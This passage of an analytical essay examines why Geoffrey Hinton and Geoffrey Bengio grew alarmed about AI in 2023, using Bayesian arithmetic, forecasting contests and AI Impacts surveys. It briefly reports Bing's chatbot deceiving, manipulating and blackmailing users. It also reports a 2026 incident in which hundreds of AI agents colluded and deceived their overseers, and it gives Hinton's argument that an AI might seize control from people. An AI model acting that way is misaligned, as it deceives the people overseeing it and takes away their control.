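On 7 April 2022, a year before Hinton's warnings, The Next Web (2022) reported that PaLM could explain jokes. Google's researchers had written the test jokes themselves, so PaLM could not simply have repeated explanations from the internet. Hinton worked at Google, and he later said that the company had chatbots "quite a long time ago" but didn't release them. If a first look at such a system had been enough to alarm him, we would expect him to have been alarmed in 2022.

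Hinton's change of mind seems to date from the winter of 2022–23. In November 2022 he was still proposing a more brain-like way to train very large networks. This fits his later account of changing his mind suddenly and recently, though it doesn't prove that he still thought brains superior, since researchers often finish projects they have begun to doubt.

The first clear sign of Hinton's alarm is an email from February 2023, which Roger Grosse, an AI researcher at the University of Toronto, described to Lambert. Hinton wrote to Grosse that the pace of AI worried him, and that people had "a good chance" of bringing humanity to an end within two decades. An email is easier to date than a change of mind, and Grosse is a witness other than Hinton, though he was recalling the email about four months later.

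The email rules out some social explanations. It came before the pause letter, the extinction statement and the press coverage of Hinton's resignation, so none of these can have started his concern. It also came before the release of GPT-4, and it shows that he was holding back when he gave CBS News his brief answer in March.

Hinton says his conversation with Grosse encouraged him to leave Google and speak out. He had written to Grosse because he was already worried, so this social influence seems to have affected what he did about his belief more than the belief itself.

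The publicity around ChatGPT is harder to rule out, because it peaked between November and February. The delay after PaLM may simply be because Hinton knew about the model for most of a year before he tried it in a way that impressed him. According to Analytics Vidhya's *What Really Made Geoffrey Hinton Into an AI Doomer*, he said in the spring of 2023 that he had asked PaLM "a few months ago" to explain a joke he had just made up. But the attention chatbots were getting that winter could easily have been why he tried it then.

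The release of ChatGPT also gave Hinton evidence about whether AI companies would stay cautious under competition. He told The Spectator that Google had behaved responsibly by keeping its chatbots unreleased, but could do so only while it was ahead. After OpenAI and Microsoft released theirs, he thought Google had no choice but to follow. Someone who had relied on the leading company's caution would then have had good reason to become more worried, even if their opinion of the technology hadn't changed.

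Hinton's later retellings mostly agree. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* reported that, at a University of Toronto event later in 2023, he again cited PaLM's explanation of a joke and the speed at which digital networks share information. At the technology conference in May, he had talked about shared learning and common-sense reasoning. Rothman's profile in November has a different model and a different joke, which involves an interview request from Fox News. That request is more likely to have come once Hinton was already famous for his warnings, so this was probably a later experience. The agreement should not count for too much, since people who give many interviews tend to settle on one version of a story.

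Evidence seems to explain what Hinton came to believe better than when he came to believe it. He names specific observations, and his conclusions follow from them if one accepts his view of understanding. But he could have made the most important observation in the spring of 2022, and as far as the record shows, he became alarmed only after people around the world had started talking about chatbots.

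### Why Hinton left Google

According to Lambert, Hinton resigned on 31 March 2023, a month before the public heard of it. He told The Spectator that his reasons were "complicated" and gave three. He was 75 and found technical work harder, because it requires remembering many fine details. He wanted to tell the public how responsible Google had been, which would be more credible if he no longer worked there. He also wanted to escape the self-censorship he thought inevitable in any organisation, even one that does not tell employees what to say.

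Hinton's resignation from Google is weaker evidence of his conviction than Time's report suggests. Time reported only that he had left to speak freely about the dangers, which makes the resignation look like a sacrifice made in protest. But he was 75 and found the work increasingly difficult, so he might well have retired around then anyway, and he did not accuse Google of any wrongdoing. His February email is better evidence of what he believed, because he wrote it to only one colleague.

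### Bengio's explanation

In a 2017 TED talk, Bengio asked his audience to "set aside your fears" about AI, because researchers were still very far from a machine that could master the world as well as even a two-year-old does. When Lambert told him in June 2023 that this sounded like LeCun, Bengio replied, "I used to say the same thing. But then came ChatGPT."

In the August essay, Bengio also explained why Russell's book had not changed his course in 2019. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He expected society to gain large benefits long before the danger arrived. He also thought that such distant AI would probably be quite different from existing systems, so it was hard to see how to design safety mechanisms for it yet.

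Someone with these beliefs could accept Russell's argument and still reasonably carry on as before. Bengio's remark about looking the other way makes his old position sound more like avoidance than it necessarily was. He thought it good that some people were working on AI safety, and he believed that regulation and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons would deal with the more immediate problems.

When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures. He found inputs that made it produce incoherent answers, and took these as a sign that it was still far from the slow, deliberate reasoning that psychologists call "system 2". Within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. He came to think that the best systems had essentially passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human. He told Lambert that he had not expected this to happen for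 decades.

GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning, and Bengio thought its developers had probably changed nothing fundamental apart from using more computing power and more or better data. This mattered to him because he had argued in several papers that deliberate reasoning required ingredients that existing systems lacked, and GPT-4 had come closer without them. He had also been working for over two years on a new training method that he thought might close the rest of the gap. He therefore concluded that human-level AI could not be centuries away, and his new estimate was 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

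Bengio's explanation is more specific than Hinton's because he names his old belief, the observation that contradicted it, and the reason that observation mattered more to him than it might to someone else. The sequence also makes publicity a less likely cause. ChatGPT was already a sensation in its first weeks, when he was still cataloguing its errors, and he changed his mind only after more experience with it. But some of his evidence was private. Nobody outside his group could easily judge whether his unfinished method would work, and researchers are often too hopeful about their own methods.

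Bengio's confidence in the new estimate is puzzling. He had just been badly wrong about the pace of the field, which might be expected to make him less certain, yet he replaced a very wide range, "decades to centuries", with a narrow one, 5 to 20 years. Hinton had mentioned the same range in May. The two were in touch, so one may have influenced the other, though 5 and 20 are such convenient numbers that they could easily have chosen them independently.

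Bengio's belief that such AI would be dangerous seems to have grown in stages. The first reasons he mentions after the pause letter concern misuse. Large language models had learned a great deal about society that bad actors could exploit, and anyone could cheaply retrain a harmless model for a malicious purpose. Programs such as AutoGPT had also shown that people could turn a chatbot into an agent that pursues goals on the internet.

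Bengio apparently adopted two further arguments later. Hinton's Cambridge talk in May convinced him, or at least helped him explain, that an AI built on the principles behind human-level intelligence would automatically become superhuman because of the advantages of digital hardware. He also read more about AI safety and concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable".

Bengio had signed the pause letter before the Cambridge talk, and the order of his essay suggests that he also did much of the reading after signing. This order makes sense if evidence was driving the change, since a shorter timeline is a good reason to study a danger that had seemed remote. It would also make sense if taking a public position made him more receptive to arguments in its favour. We can't distinguish between these explanations from his account, and he acknowledged in the essay that cognitive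 biases were most likely still affecting his thinking.

### Emotion, family and identity

The press described both men's feelings more dramatically than the men themselves did. On 31 May 2023 the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Fortune (2023) repeated the word the same day, and also included LeCun among those calling on the industry to slow down. Lambert repeated "lost" three weeks later. Bengio began his August essay by denying that he had said it. He had told the BBC that the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking" for people who had built their careers and identities around the idea of doing something useful for humanity.

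Hinton's supposed regret has a similar history. Prakash (2023) wrote in the headline of *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* that Hinton "regrets his life's work". But Hinton told The Spectator as the same news broke, "I don't really have regrets", and WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* described him as scared but not regretful. He distinguished between a decision that turned out badly and one that was wrong when he made it. He later said that people might have been better off never developing AI, a remark in the headline of TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off*, but this is compatible with that distinction.

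In Bengio's own account, emotion mainly delayed his change of mind. He wrote that people want to see their work as good, so they tend to brush aside the thought that it might be greatly destructive, or find comfort in reassuring arguments. In 2019 he understood Russell's argument intellectually but had not digested what it meant for his career. If he is right, an unbiased researcher with the same evidence would have worried earlier than he did.

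Bengio also wrote that his 20-month-old grandchild was "very present" in his thoughts. A new grandchild could make the next few decades feel more important, which could help explain why he found the danger so hard to dismiss once he had noticed it. But the child must have been born around December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT, and Bengio was not yet alarmed in 2022, so this can't explain why he changed his mind when he did.

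Hinton's emotions are harder to interpret. He told The Spectator in early May that he had been unable to sleep for months. Later that month he told his Cambridge audience that he still couldn't take the danger seriously emotionally, and Lambert found him relaxed and amused at home. "Emotionally, I don't believe what I'm saying," he told Lambert. "I just believe it intellectually." He thought this was because it was "too awful".

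This is close to how Bengio described himself in 2019, when he accepted an argument without being moved by it. But Bengio carried on with his research then, while Hinton was giving public warnings in 2023. The most obvious difference is that Hinton's timeline was far shorter than Bengio's had been. This suggests that the shorter timeline was enough to make Hinton warn the public, even though he did not yet feel the worry emotionally.

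### Their positions since 2023

Hinton has given several probabilities of catastrophe, but they aren't comparable. In May 2023 he told The Spectator that he didn't want to give a number. When pressed, he said that someone with two alternatives and very little understanding of what is going on should say 50%. *Geoffrey Hinton warns Toast risk is 10-20% for humanity* (Shaw, 2026) reported a figure of 10–20% in October 2026, which Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called unscientific and wrong. The 50% expressed Hinton's ignorance more than any calculation, so the lower figure doesn't show that he had become much less worried.

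Hinton's public statements have become more urgent. After briefing US senators in September 2026, he told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). In November, he warned that companies were creating "alien beings" (Kennedy, 2026, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*). He had used the same comparison in May 2023, when he said it was as if aliens had landed and people had not noticed because they spoke such good English.

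His argument about subgoals is also the same, though more refined. He asked people to imagine an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people. A very intelligent one would realise that its users wanted less carbon dioxide so that people could live in a better world. But even that system might take control away from people, because this would often be the easiest way to get things done.

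In 2023 Hinton had to present this mostly as a prediction. By 2026 he could point to a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents worked together and deceived the researchers who were supposed to oversee them. Such later events can't explain why he became worried in 2023, and they make it hard to tell whether his concern would have lasted without new evidence.

Bengio changed his research as well as his opinions. For almost a decade before 2023, he had tried to give deep learning the ability to reason deliberately. In the August essay, he described himself as one of those who had been "racing ahead" towards systems that nobody knew how to control. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that aims to build AI to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own.

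## Were the new models strong enough evidence for so large a change?

Hinton and Bengio said they shortened their timelines because of PaLM, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Both had thought human-level AI was at least decades away, and both now put it 5 to 20 years away. People can sincerely change their minds for reasons too weak to justify the change, so sincerity alone doesn't show how much these models should have shortened their timelines, given their earlier views.

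### What the models could do in 2022 and 2023

In April 2022, Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion connections, more than three times as many as OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, reported that PaLM beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 standard tests of English. It also scored higher than the average person who tried them on 58 tasks from a newer, more varied collection.

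PaLM's ability to explain jokes got the most attention, since people had called humour "the holy grail of AI", according to The Next Web. Its arithmetic may have been better evidence. PaLM solved 58% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems on which children aged 9 to 12 average about 60%. The previous best score was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that researchers had trained on 7,500 such problems and given a calculator and a separate answer-checker. PaLM's developers showed it only eight worked examples with the intermediate steps written out.

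The table compares PaLM with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the series behind ChatGPT. PaLM's GSM8K score comes from Google and the other figures from OpenAI. Later models have long since surpassed all three.

| Test | PaLM | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 58% | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| School science questions | 85.2% | 85.2% | 96.3% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 85.1% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
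| Writing short Python programs | 26.2% | 48.1% | 67.0% |

GPT-3.5 was clearly better than Google's PaLM only at programming, so a researcher who had read the PaLM results in April 2022 learned little from ChatGPT's test scores, though they could now use such a system for hours. GPT-4 was a real advance, although OpenAI had included some of the GSM8K practice problems in its training data. It was still poor at harder reasoning. It scored 30 out of 150 on a mathematics contest for secondary-school students, around the bottom tenth of entrants, and solved 3 of 45 hard programming puzzles.

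The best record of what people expected comes from a forecasting contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, set up in August 2021. Professional forecasters competed for prize money by predicting the best score that any AI system would reach by 30 June 2022 on each of four tests. One was MATH, a set of competition math problems that Steinhardt's group had compiled. The best system solved 6.9% of them when the contest began, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by the deadline. The result was 50.3%, as Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in*. On MMLU, the multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%.

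Steinhardt had thought the forecasters were too optimistic about MATH, and he suspected that the median machine learning researcher would have predicted even less progress than he did. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do. The forecasts missed by so much partly because of luck, since Google published the 50.3% result on the day they closed. But Steinhardt had also paid a separate group of forecasters to predict the score for 2026, and they had given only about a one-in-four chance that it would be above 50.3% even by then.

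### How far a surprise should move a timeline

We can use Bayes' rule to compare the strength of the evidence with the size of a change in belief. The rule is simplest with odds, where a 10% chance is 1 to 9 and a 90% chance is 9 to 1. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival.

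As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance of human-level AI within 20 years. To reach 90%, the odds have to rise from 1/9 to 9, which takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 81. If the researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if human-level AI arrives, and that estimate stays the same, the overall risk of an AI catastrophe over that period rises from 2% (10% of 20%) to 18% (90% of 20%).

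The ratio needed depends heavily on the starting point:

| Starting belief in human-level AI within 20 years | Ratio needed to reach 50% | Ratio needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 891 |
| 10% | 9 | 81 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 21 |

Suppose there was a 90% chance that someone would build a model as good as GPT-4 by 2023 if human-level AI was less than 20 years away. For the new models to supply a ratio of 81, that chance must have been only about 1.1% if human-level AI was further away.

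A chance of 1.1% seems too low. It is easy to imagine a world in which a language model passes the bar exam and engineers then spend decades trying to make it reliable or able to finish long projects. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, points out that a machine's victory at chess had already turned out to be weaker evidence about AI in general than people had thought. A researcher who gave GPT-4 a 10% chance of existing in such a world would get a ratio of 9 and should move from 10% to 50%.

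A surprising result is not necessarily strong evidence. The MATH score surprised the forecasters, but it might have been unlikely whether human-level AI was near or far off. If they would have given it a 4% chance in the first case and a 2% chance in the second, the likelihood ratio is only 2.

The jokes, the exam results and the programming all came from developers training larger networks on more text. Once a researcher has seen one of these abilities, the others are much less surprising, so counting each at full strength would count some of the same evidence several times. If the researcher gives each ability a ratio of 4.3, multiplying the three ratios gives about 80. But if the second and third abilities add nothing to the first, the researcher should stop at about 32%.

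A move from 10% to about 50% therefore looks defensible. Reaching 90% requires a higher starting point or further evidence, such as the evidence Bengio thought he had from his group's unfinished training method.

### Evidence about the timeline and evidence about danger

In the illustration, evidence that human-level AI is coming soon can't raise the researcher's estimate of the overall risk above the conditional risk of 20%, however impressive the models become.

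Carlsmith gives an example from Katja Grace, a researcher who runs surveys about AI. You are in a boat on a river, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign saying so one mile ahead. When you pass that point and see no sign, you become certain that there is a waterfall, but your chance of dying rises only to 10%, because you have learned nothing about its size. If you suddenly feel that you have a 50% chance of dying, either you have noticed something else or your earlier estimate was wrong.

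GPT-4's exam results were mostly evidence that powerful AI was coming. Some other events that winter were evidence about how dangerous it might be. Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced what Carlsmith describes as deception, manipulation and blackmail in February 2023, though he did not think this was the most worrying kind. Microsoft's chief executive announced that a race had started, which supported Hinton's worry about competition between companies.

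But there was also reassuring evidence. OpenAI had people compare answers to 5,214 prompts, and they preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's 70.2% of the time. Anyone who had feared that more capable systems would be worse at grasping what people wanted had some reason to worry less. (A system can understand what people want and still not do it, so this shouldn't have reassured them much.)

Estimates of the conditional risk can also change without any new model. In 2021 Carlsmith published a 5% estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070. He had put the chance of sufficiently advanced systems by then at 65%, so his estimate of the risk if they were built was about 8%. Soon afterwards he imagined facing a machine that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, and realised that he would be much more than 8% worried. He more than doubled his overall estimate. He was not sure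 he had received enough new evidence to justify the increase, and thought he might have been wrong before.

A forecasting tournament in 2022 brought together 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction on general subjects. By 2025 the organisers could check their forecasts on 38 short-term questions about subjects including AI, energy and weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about existential risk. This suggests that being right about AI progress does not make someone a reliable judge of its dangers, though the evidence is weak because most of the questions had little to do with AI catastrophe.

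### Why not in 2020?

Much of the evidence was public before 2022, so a rational researcher should arguably have changed their mind earlier. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, could do a new task after seeing a few examples, without further training. Researchers had also published scaling laws, formulas for how a model's prediction error falls as developers use more computing power. Carlsmith dates these to 2017 or 2020, "depending on what you count", and says he knew people who took them seriously at the time.

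The scaling laws worked well for GPT-4. OpenAI fitted the formula

L(C) = aC<sup>b</sup> + c

to much smaller models. L is the model's error when it predicts the next piece of text, C is the computing power used in training, and a, b and c are constants. The constant b is negative, so the error falls towards c as C grows. None of the smaller models had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, yet the formula predicted GPT-4's final error accurately. By this measure, GPT-4 was exactly as good as its developers had expected.

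GPT-4's test scores did not surprise everyone outside OpenAI either. In July 2022, after his contest, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for two tests, MMLU and MATH. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt 2023) compared them with the best results a year later, which both came from GPT-4 or a version of it. His forecast was slightly too low for MMLU and slightly too high for MATH. The forecasting site Metaculus, which combines many people's predictions, did about as well. For people who followed the tests closely, the big surprise had come by the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT.

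There are three good replies to this objection, though none of them answers it completely.

Progress might have stopped. One reader of Carlsmith's essay recalled an argument from about 2018 to 2021 that used the same trends to predict a slump. OpenAI had said that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a single run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025, which nobody could pay, so progress would soon stall unless human-level AI came first. Scaling laws also predict a model's average error much better than its specific abilities. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities "remain hard to predict" and cited a task on which larger models had been getting worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Narang and Chowdhery noted that increasing the size of earlier models had helped less on reasoning problems.

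The continued success of scaling was a good reason for researchers to raise their estimates in 2023, but not to raise them very far. Suppose our researcher who gave human-level AI within 20 years a 10% chance had also thought there was a 50% chance that progress would stall before anyone built something like GPT-4, and that a stall would rule out human-level AI in that time. Once GPT-4 exists, the researcher can discard the half of the possibilities in which progress stalled. All of the original 10% was in the other half, so the estimate doubles to 20%.

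A larger change can be justified if reasoning had seemed to need new ingredients, as it did to Bengio before ChatGPT. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that human-level AI needs some ingredient that existing systems lack. They put the chance of human-level AI within 20 years at 3% if the ingredient is needed and 70% if it isn't, which makes about 10% overall. GPT-4 then reasons much better than they thought possible, and they become only 30% sure that the ingredient is needed. Their overall estimate rises to about 50%. For that change to be reasonable, reasoning as good as GPT-4's has to be 21 times as probable if the ingredient is unnecessary as it is if the ingredient is needed. Someone who had confidently predicted that such models would fail at reasoning might well think so. But PaLM's arithmetic in April 2022 and the MATH result that June should already have made the same person less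 sure that the ingredient was needed.

A demonstration can also test an argument that people had discounted. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that many machine learning researchers distrust strong conclusions from abstract arguments when there is little direct evidence. This is a reasonable habit in a field where confident predictions have often failed. The people who said in 2020 that larger models would learn to reason were making such an argument, and GPT-4 was evidence that they understood something their critics had missed. That could be a reason to listen to their other claims, including those about danger, although the tournament results suggest it is a weak one.

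Carlsmith would accept only part of this. If you know that a demonstration would convince you, and you think it is fairly likely to happen, you should already be partly convinced. In particular, you should never think there is more than a 50% chance that your probability for something will later double. A researcher who in 2020 gave some danger a 1% probability, and expected to raise it to 10% as soon as a chatbot could reason, must have thought such a chatbot quite unlikely.

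Carlsmith had expected language models to improve quickly, but when he first used the new ones, he still had a strong feeling that AI was the "real deal". He concluded that his instincts had not reflected information he already had. For people like him, the new models mostly made AI risk more salient, and their reaction in 2023 was partly a delayed reaction to the evidence of 2020.

A belief can be reasonable even if it comes late. If Hinton and Bengio had not thought carefully about GPT-3 or the scaling laws when these came out, in 2023 they had several years of evidence to consider at once. Together, that evidence supports a much bigger change than ChatGPT and GPT-4 do alone. The objection works better against the idea that the new models explain when the change happened. Someone who responded promptly to published results would have become concerned in stages between 2020 and the summer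 of 2022. Something else, such as hands-on use or publicity, must explain why so many people reacted the following winter.

### Did fluent language mislead the experts?

Critics of the warnings had a different objection, that the models sounded more intelligent than they were. When a person explains a joke clearly in writing, we can safely infer that they understand it, because people who don't understand a joke usually can't explain it. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing might produce the same explanation without understanding the joke.

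Exams have a similar problem. Bar examiners ask a small number of questions and assume that a person who can answer them can do much else. GPT-4's results were too uneven for that assumption to hold. It scored around the 99th percentile on the verbal part of an exam for entry to graduate school but between the 8th and 22nd percentile on an English literature exam for secondary-school students, a combination few people would have.

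The objection is strongest against the evidence from jokes. Google chose which of PaLM's explanations to publish, and gave PaLM two examples to imitate. A few chosen successes show what a model can do at its best, but not how often it fails. Hinton made up his own joke, which is a better test, but he judged the answer himself.

This objection is much weaker against tests where style doesn't count. A program either works or doesn't, and a math word problem has one correct number. GPT-4 got 92% on GSM8K, a set of these word problems. Bengio's reasons rely more on progress in reasoning than Hinton's do, so the objection counts more against Hinton's change of mind than Bengio's. Even if GPT-4 had no understanding in the human sense, the timeline depends on what such systems can do.

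### How the forecasts of 2023 turned out

In autumn 2023, half a year after GPT-4's release, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about when AI would be able to do various tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the researchers' combined forecast gave AI an even chance of proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals within 22 years, and of solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by about 2050.

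The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each one. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, in 1859. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checking programs had accepted the proof, the Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

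One could object that the Riemann Hypothesis result doesn't answer the survey's question about what AI could do, because Alpöge had guided Claude for months. He wrote that he had set up the right approach, but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). But it was not an isolated success. OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in September (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*), and it released 377 further results in October, most of them from a single prompt (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

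The survey's forecast was therefore about 24 years too late. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 27 years, which left some chance of a much earlier date, so one early success does not prove that the forecast was foolish. But other forecasts about AI and mathematics also underestimated progress. In July 2025, AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the 2022 tournament, specialists had given this outcome an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%.

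Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close to the results.

| Forecast | Expected | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems (MATH), by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Steinhardt |
| Resisting images altered to fool AI, by June 2022 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower | Steinhardt |
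| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath), 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld), 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Epoch AI |
| A long-standing problem in mathematics | About 2050 | 2026 | Grace and colleagues |

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air. They did not underestimate new technology in general, so their underestimates of AI seem to reflect something specific to AI or to how people think about it.

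### What later success can show

These results make the shorter timelines of 2023 look better than the ones they replaced, but do not yet confirm them. Hinton and Bengio's range of 5 to 20 years only begins in 2028, and a system that can prove theorems may still be worse than people at many other tasks.

The Riemann proof also came too late to have convinced anyone in 2023. One researcher might have shortened their timeline after weeks of testing GPT-4, and another because everyone at a conference had. Events by the end of 2026 would have supported both estimates equally. Later success is evidence that an estimate was good, but it doesn't show that the person had good reasons for it.

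Later AI progress is only indirect evidence about why researchers became worried in 2023. Because progress continued, we know that they could have seen a real trend that year. If it had collapsed in 2024, we might suspect that there had never been much of a trend to notice, and that excitement had carried them along. But continued progress doesn't show that they became worried because of the trend, since newspapers and worried friends could also have led them to worry.

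Hindsight can also make people who did not change their minds look more foolish than they were. According to Mowshowitz, Metaculus's forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still in the 2040s in July 2026, and around 2035 just before the announcement. Some of those predictions were probably out of date, because people do not always revise them. Even so, many forecasters did not expect the proof so soon, although they had seen three more years of progress than Hinton and Bengio had in 2023. It would be unfair to call someone irrational for not expecting it in 2023.

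The proof is much less informative about conditional risk. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, argued after the announcement that the same methods should make AI better at anything people can reliably test, including building better AI. If he is right, his point is mainly another reason to expect powerful systems soon. A researcher who believed in 2023 that superhuman AI was close but harmless could have predicted the month of the proof, and would have no reason to drop either belief now.

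## Did machine learning researchers as a whole change their minds?

Journalists wrote about Hinton and Bengio partly because their change of mind was so striking, so the two may not be typical of their field. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asked AI researchers the same questions before and after the events of 2023, so its surveys can help show whether others changed their minds too. It finished one survey in August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT came out, and repeated it in October 2023, about four months after the extinction statement. It had also asked many of the same questions in 2016.

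### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts invited people who had recently published at leading AI venues to take its surveys. In 2016 and 2022 it used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three other conferences and one journal, and wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in any of the six. It offered a $50 reward for taking part, and 15% of the roughly 18,500 people who received an invitation did so.

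One timeline question asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other asked about "full automation of labour", when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance for three fixed numbers of years ahead. The survey team then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

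The table gives the main results from Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts put most questions to a random subset of respondents, so each figure is based on fewer people than the total number of respondents.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| 10% chance that machines outperform people at every task | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of the same | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
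| 10% chance of full automation of labour | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of the same | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| AI causes human extinction or similar, median | Not asked | 5% | 5% |
| AI causes human extinction or similar, mean | Not asked | 15.7% | 16.2% |

The 13-year move from 2060 to 2047 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues tested it among the respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities. If opinion had stayed the same, a difference that large would appear in only about one in 10,000 surveys.

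The 48-year shift in the forecast for full automation is larger, but it is weaker evidence that researchers changed their minds. The forecast date had moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, and only 97 people answered the question in 2016 and 202 in 2022. Much of the 48-year shift may simply have corrected an odd result in 2022.

Forecasts for particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. One reason is that respondents already expected most of these tasks within about ten years, which left little room for a large shift. Researchers' general impression of AI may also have changed more in 2023 than their view of any specific ability.

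The dates of the surveys also matter. When researchers answered in the summer of 2022, GPT-3 and the scaling laws had been public for about two years and Google had already announced PaLM. Yet the date for machines outperforming people at every task was only one year earlier than it had been in 2016. It then moved 13 years in the next 14 months. The field seems to have reacted as late as Hinton did, to chatbots it could use and read about in the newspapers more than to published results. (Most AI researchers don't work on language models, so many of them may never have looked closely at PaLM.)

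### Why the extinction estimates stayed the same

Researchers expected superhuman machines 13 years sooner but didn't think extinction any more likely. These answers are compatible because the extinction question had no deadline. A researcher who is sure that someone will eventually build such machines should answer with the probability of extinction if the machines are built, whether they expect them in 2060 or in 2047. The timeline matters in Bengio's poll only because he asked about the next ten years.

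In 2023 AI Impacts added a version of the question limited to the next 100 years, and the median was again 5%. The limit makes little difference because 2047 and 2060 both fall well within it.

The answers therefore suggest that researchers' timelines changed while their estimates of conditional risk did not. Hinton's views changed similarly, since his main doubt about controlling more intelligent machines was the same in 2015 and 2023. If every respondent had reacted as he did, the extinction figures might have looked much as they do in the table. So the figures don't show whether researchers started to find the danger more urgent.

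Some of the other questions come closer to measuring urgency. In 2023, 70% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research higher priority, only slightly more than in 2022. Half a year after the pause letter, AI Impacts asked respondents what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower pace while 38% chose a faster one. Whatever effect the new models had on researchers' timelines, most of the field still did not think AI should slow down.

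The figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that fear simply spread through the field. Respondents answered anonymously in October 2023, after months of headlines about extinction and two famous open letters. Their average answer to the question about extinction had hardly changed.

In a related question, AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean probability given to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The probability given to extremely good outcomes also fell slightly, so researchers seem to have become slightly less likely to expect either extreme.

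A researcher surrounded by people excited about ChatGPT might still shorten their timeline without becoming more afraid. The surveys can't distinguish this kind of social influence from a reasonable response to GPT-4.

These results also count against the idea that anyone who sees how capable the models are will become worried. If that were generally true, concern should have risen at least somewhat when the expected date moved 13 years earlier. An earlier date is even a good reason to be slightly more concerned, since it leaves less time to prepare.

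Perhaps the most important number in the table is the 5% from 2022, because it means that before ChatGPT existed, half the researchers who answered that question already put the chance of extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5% or more. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes had also been 5% in 2016. Prominent researchers' talk of extinction in 2023 was new to the public, but the probabilities they mentioned would not have looked unusual in an anonymous survey seven years earlier. The changes in 2023 must have been largely in researchers' timelines, the attention they gave to the danger, and their willingness to talk about it.

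### What the averages could hide

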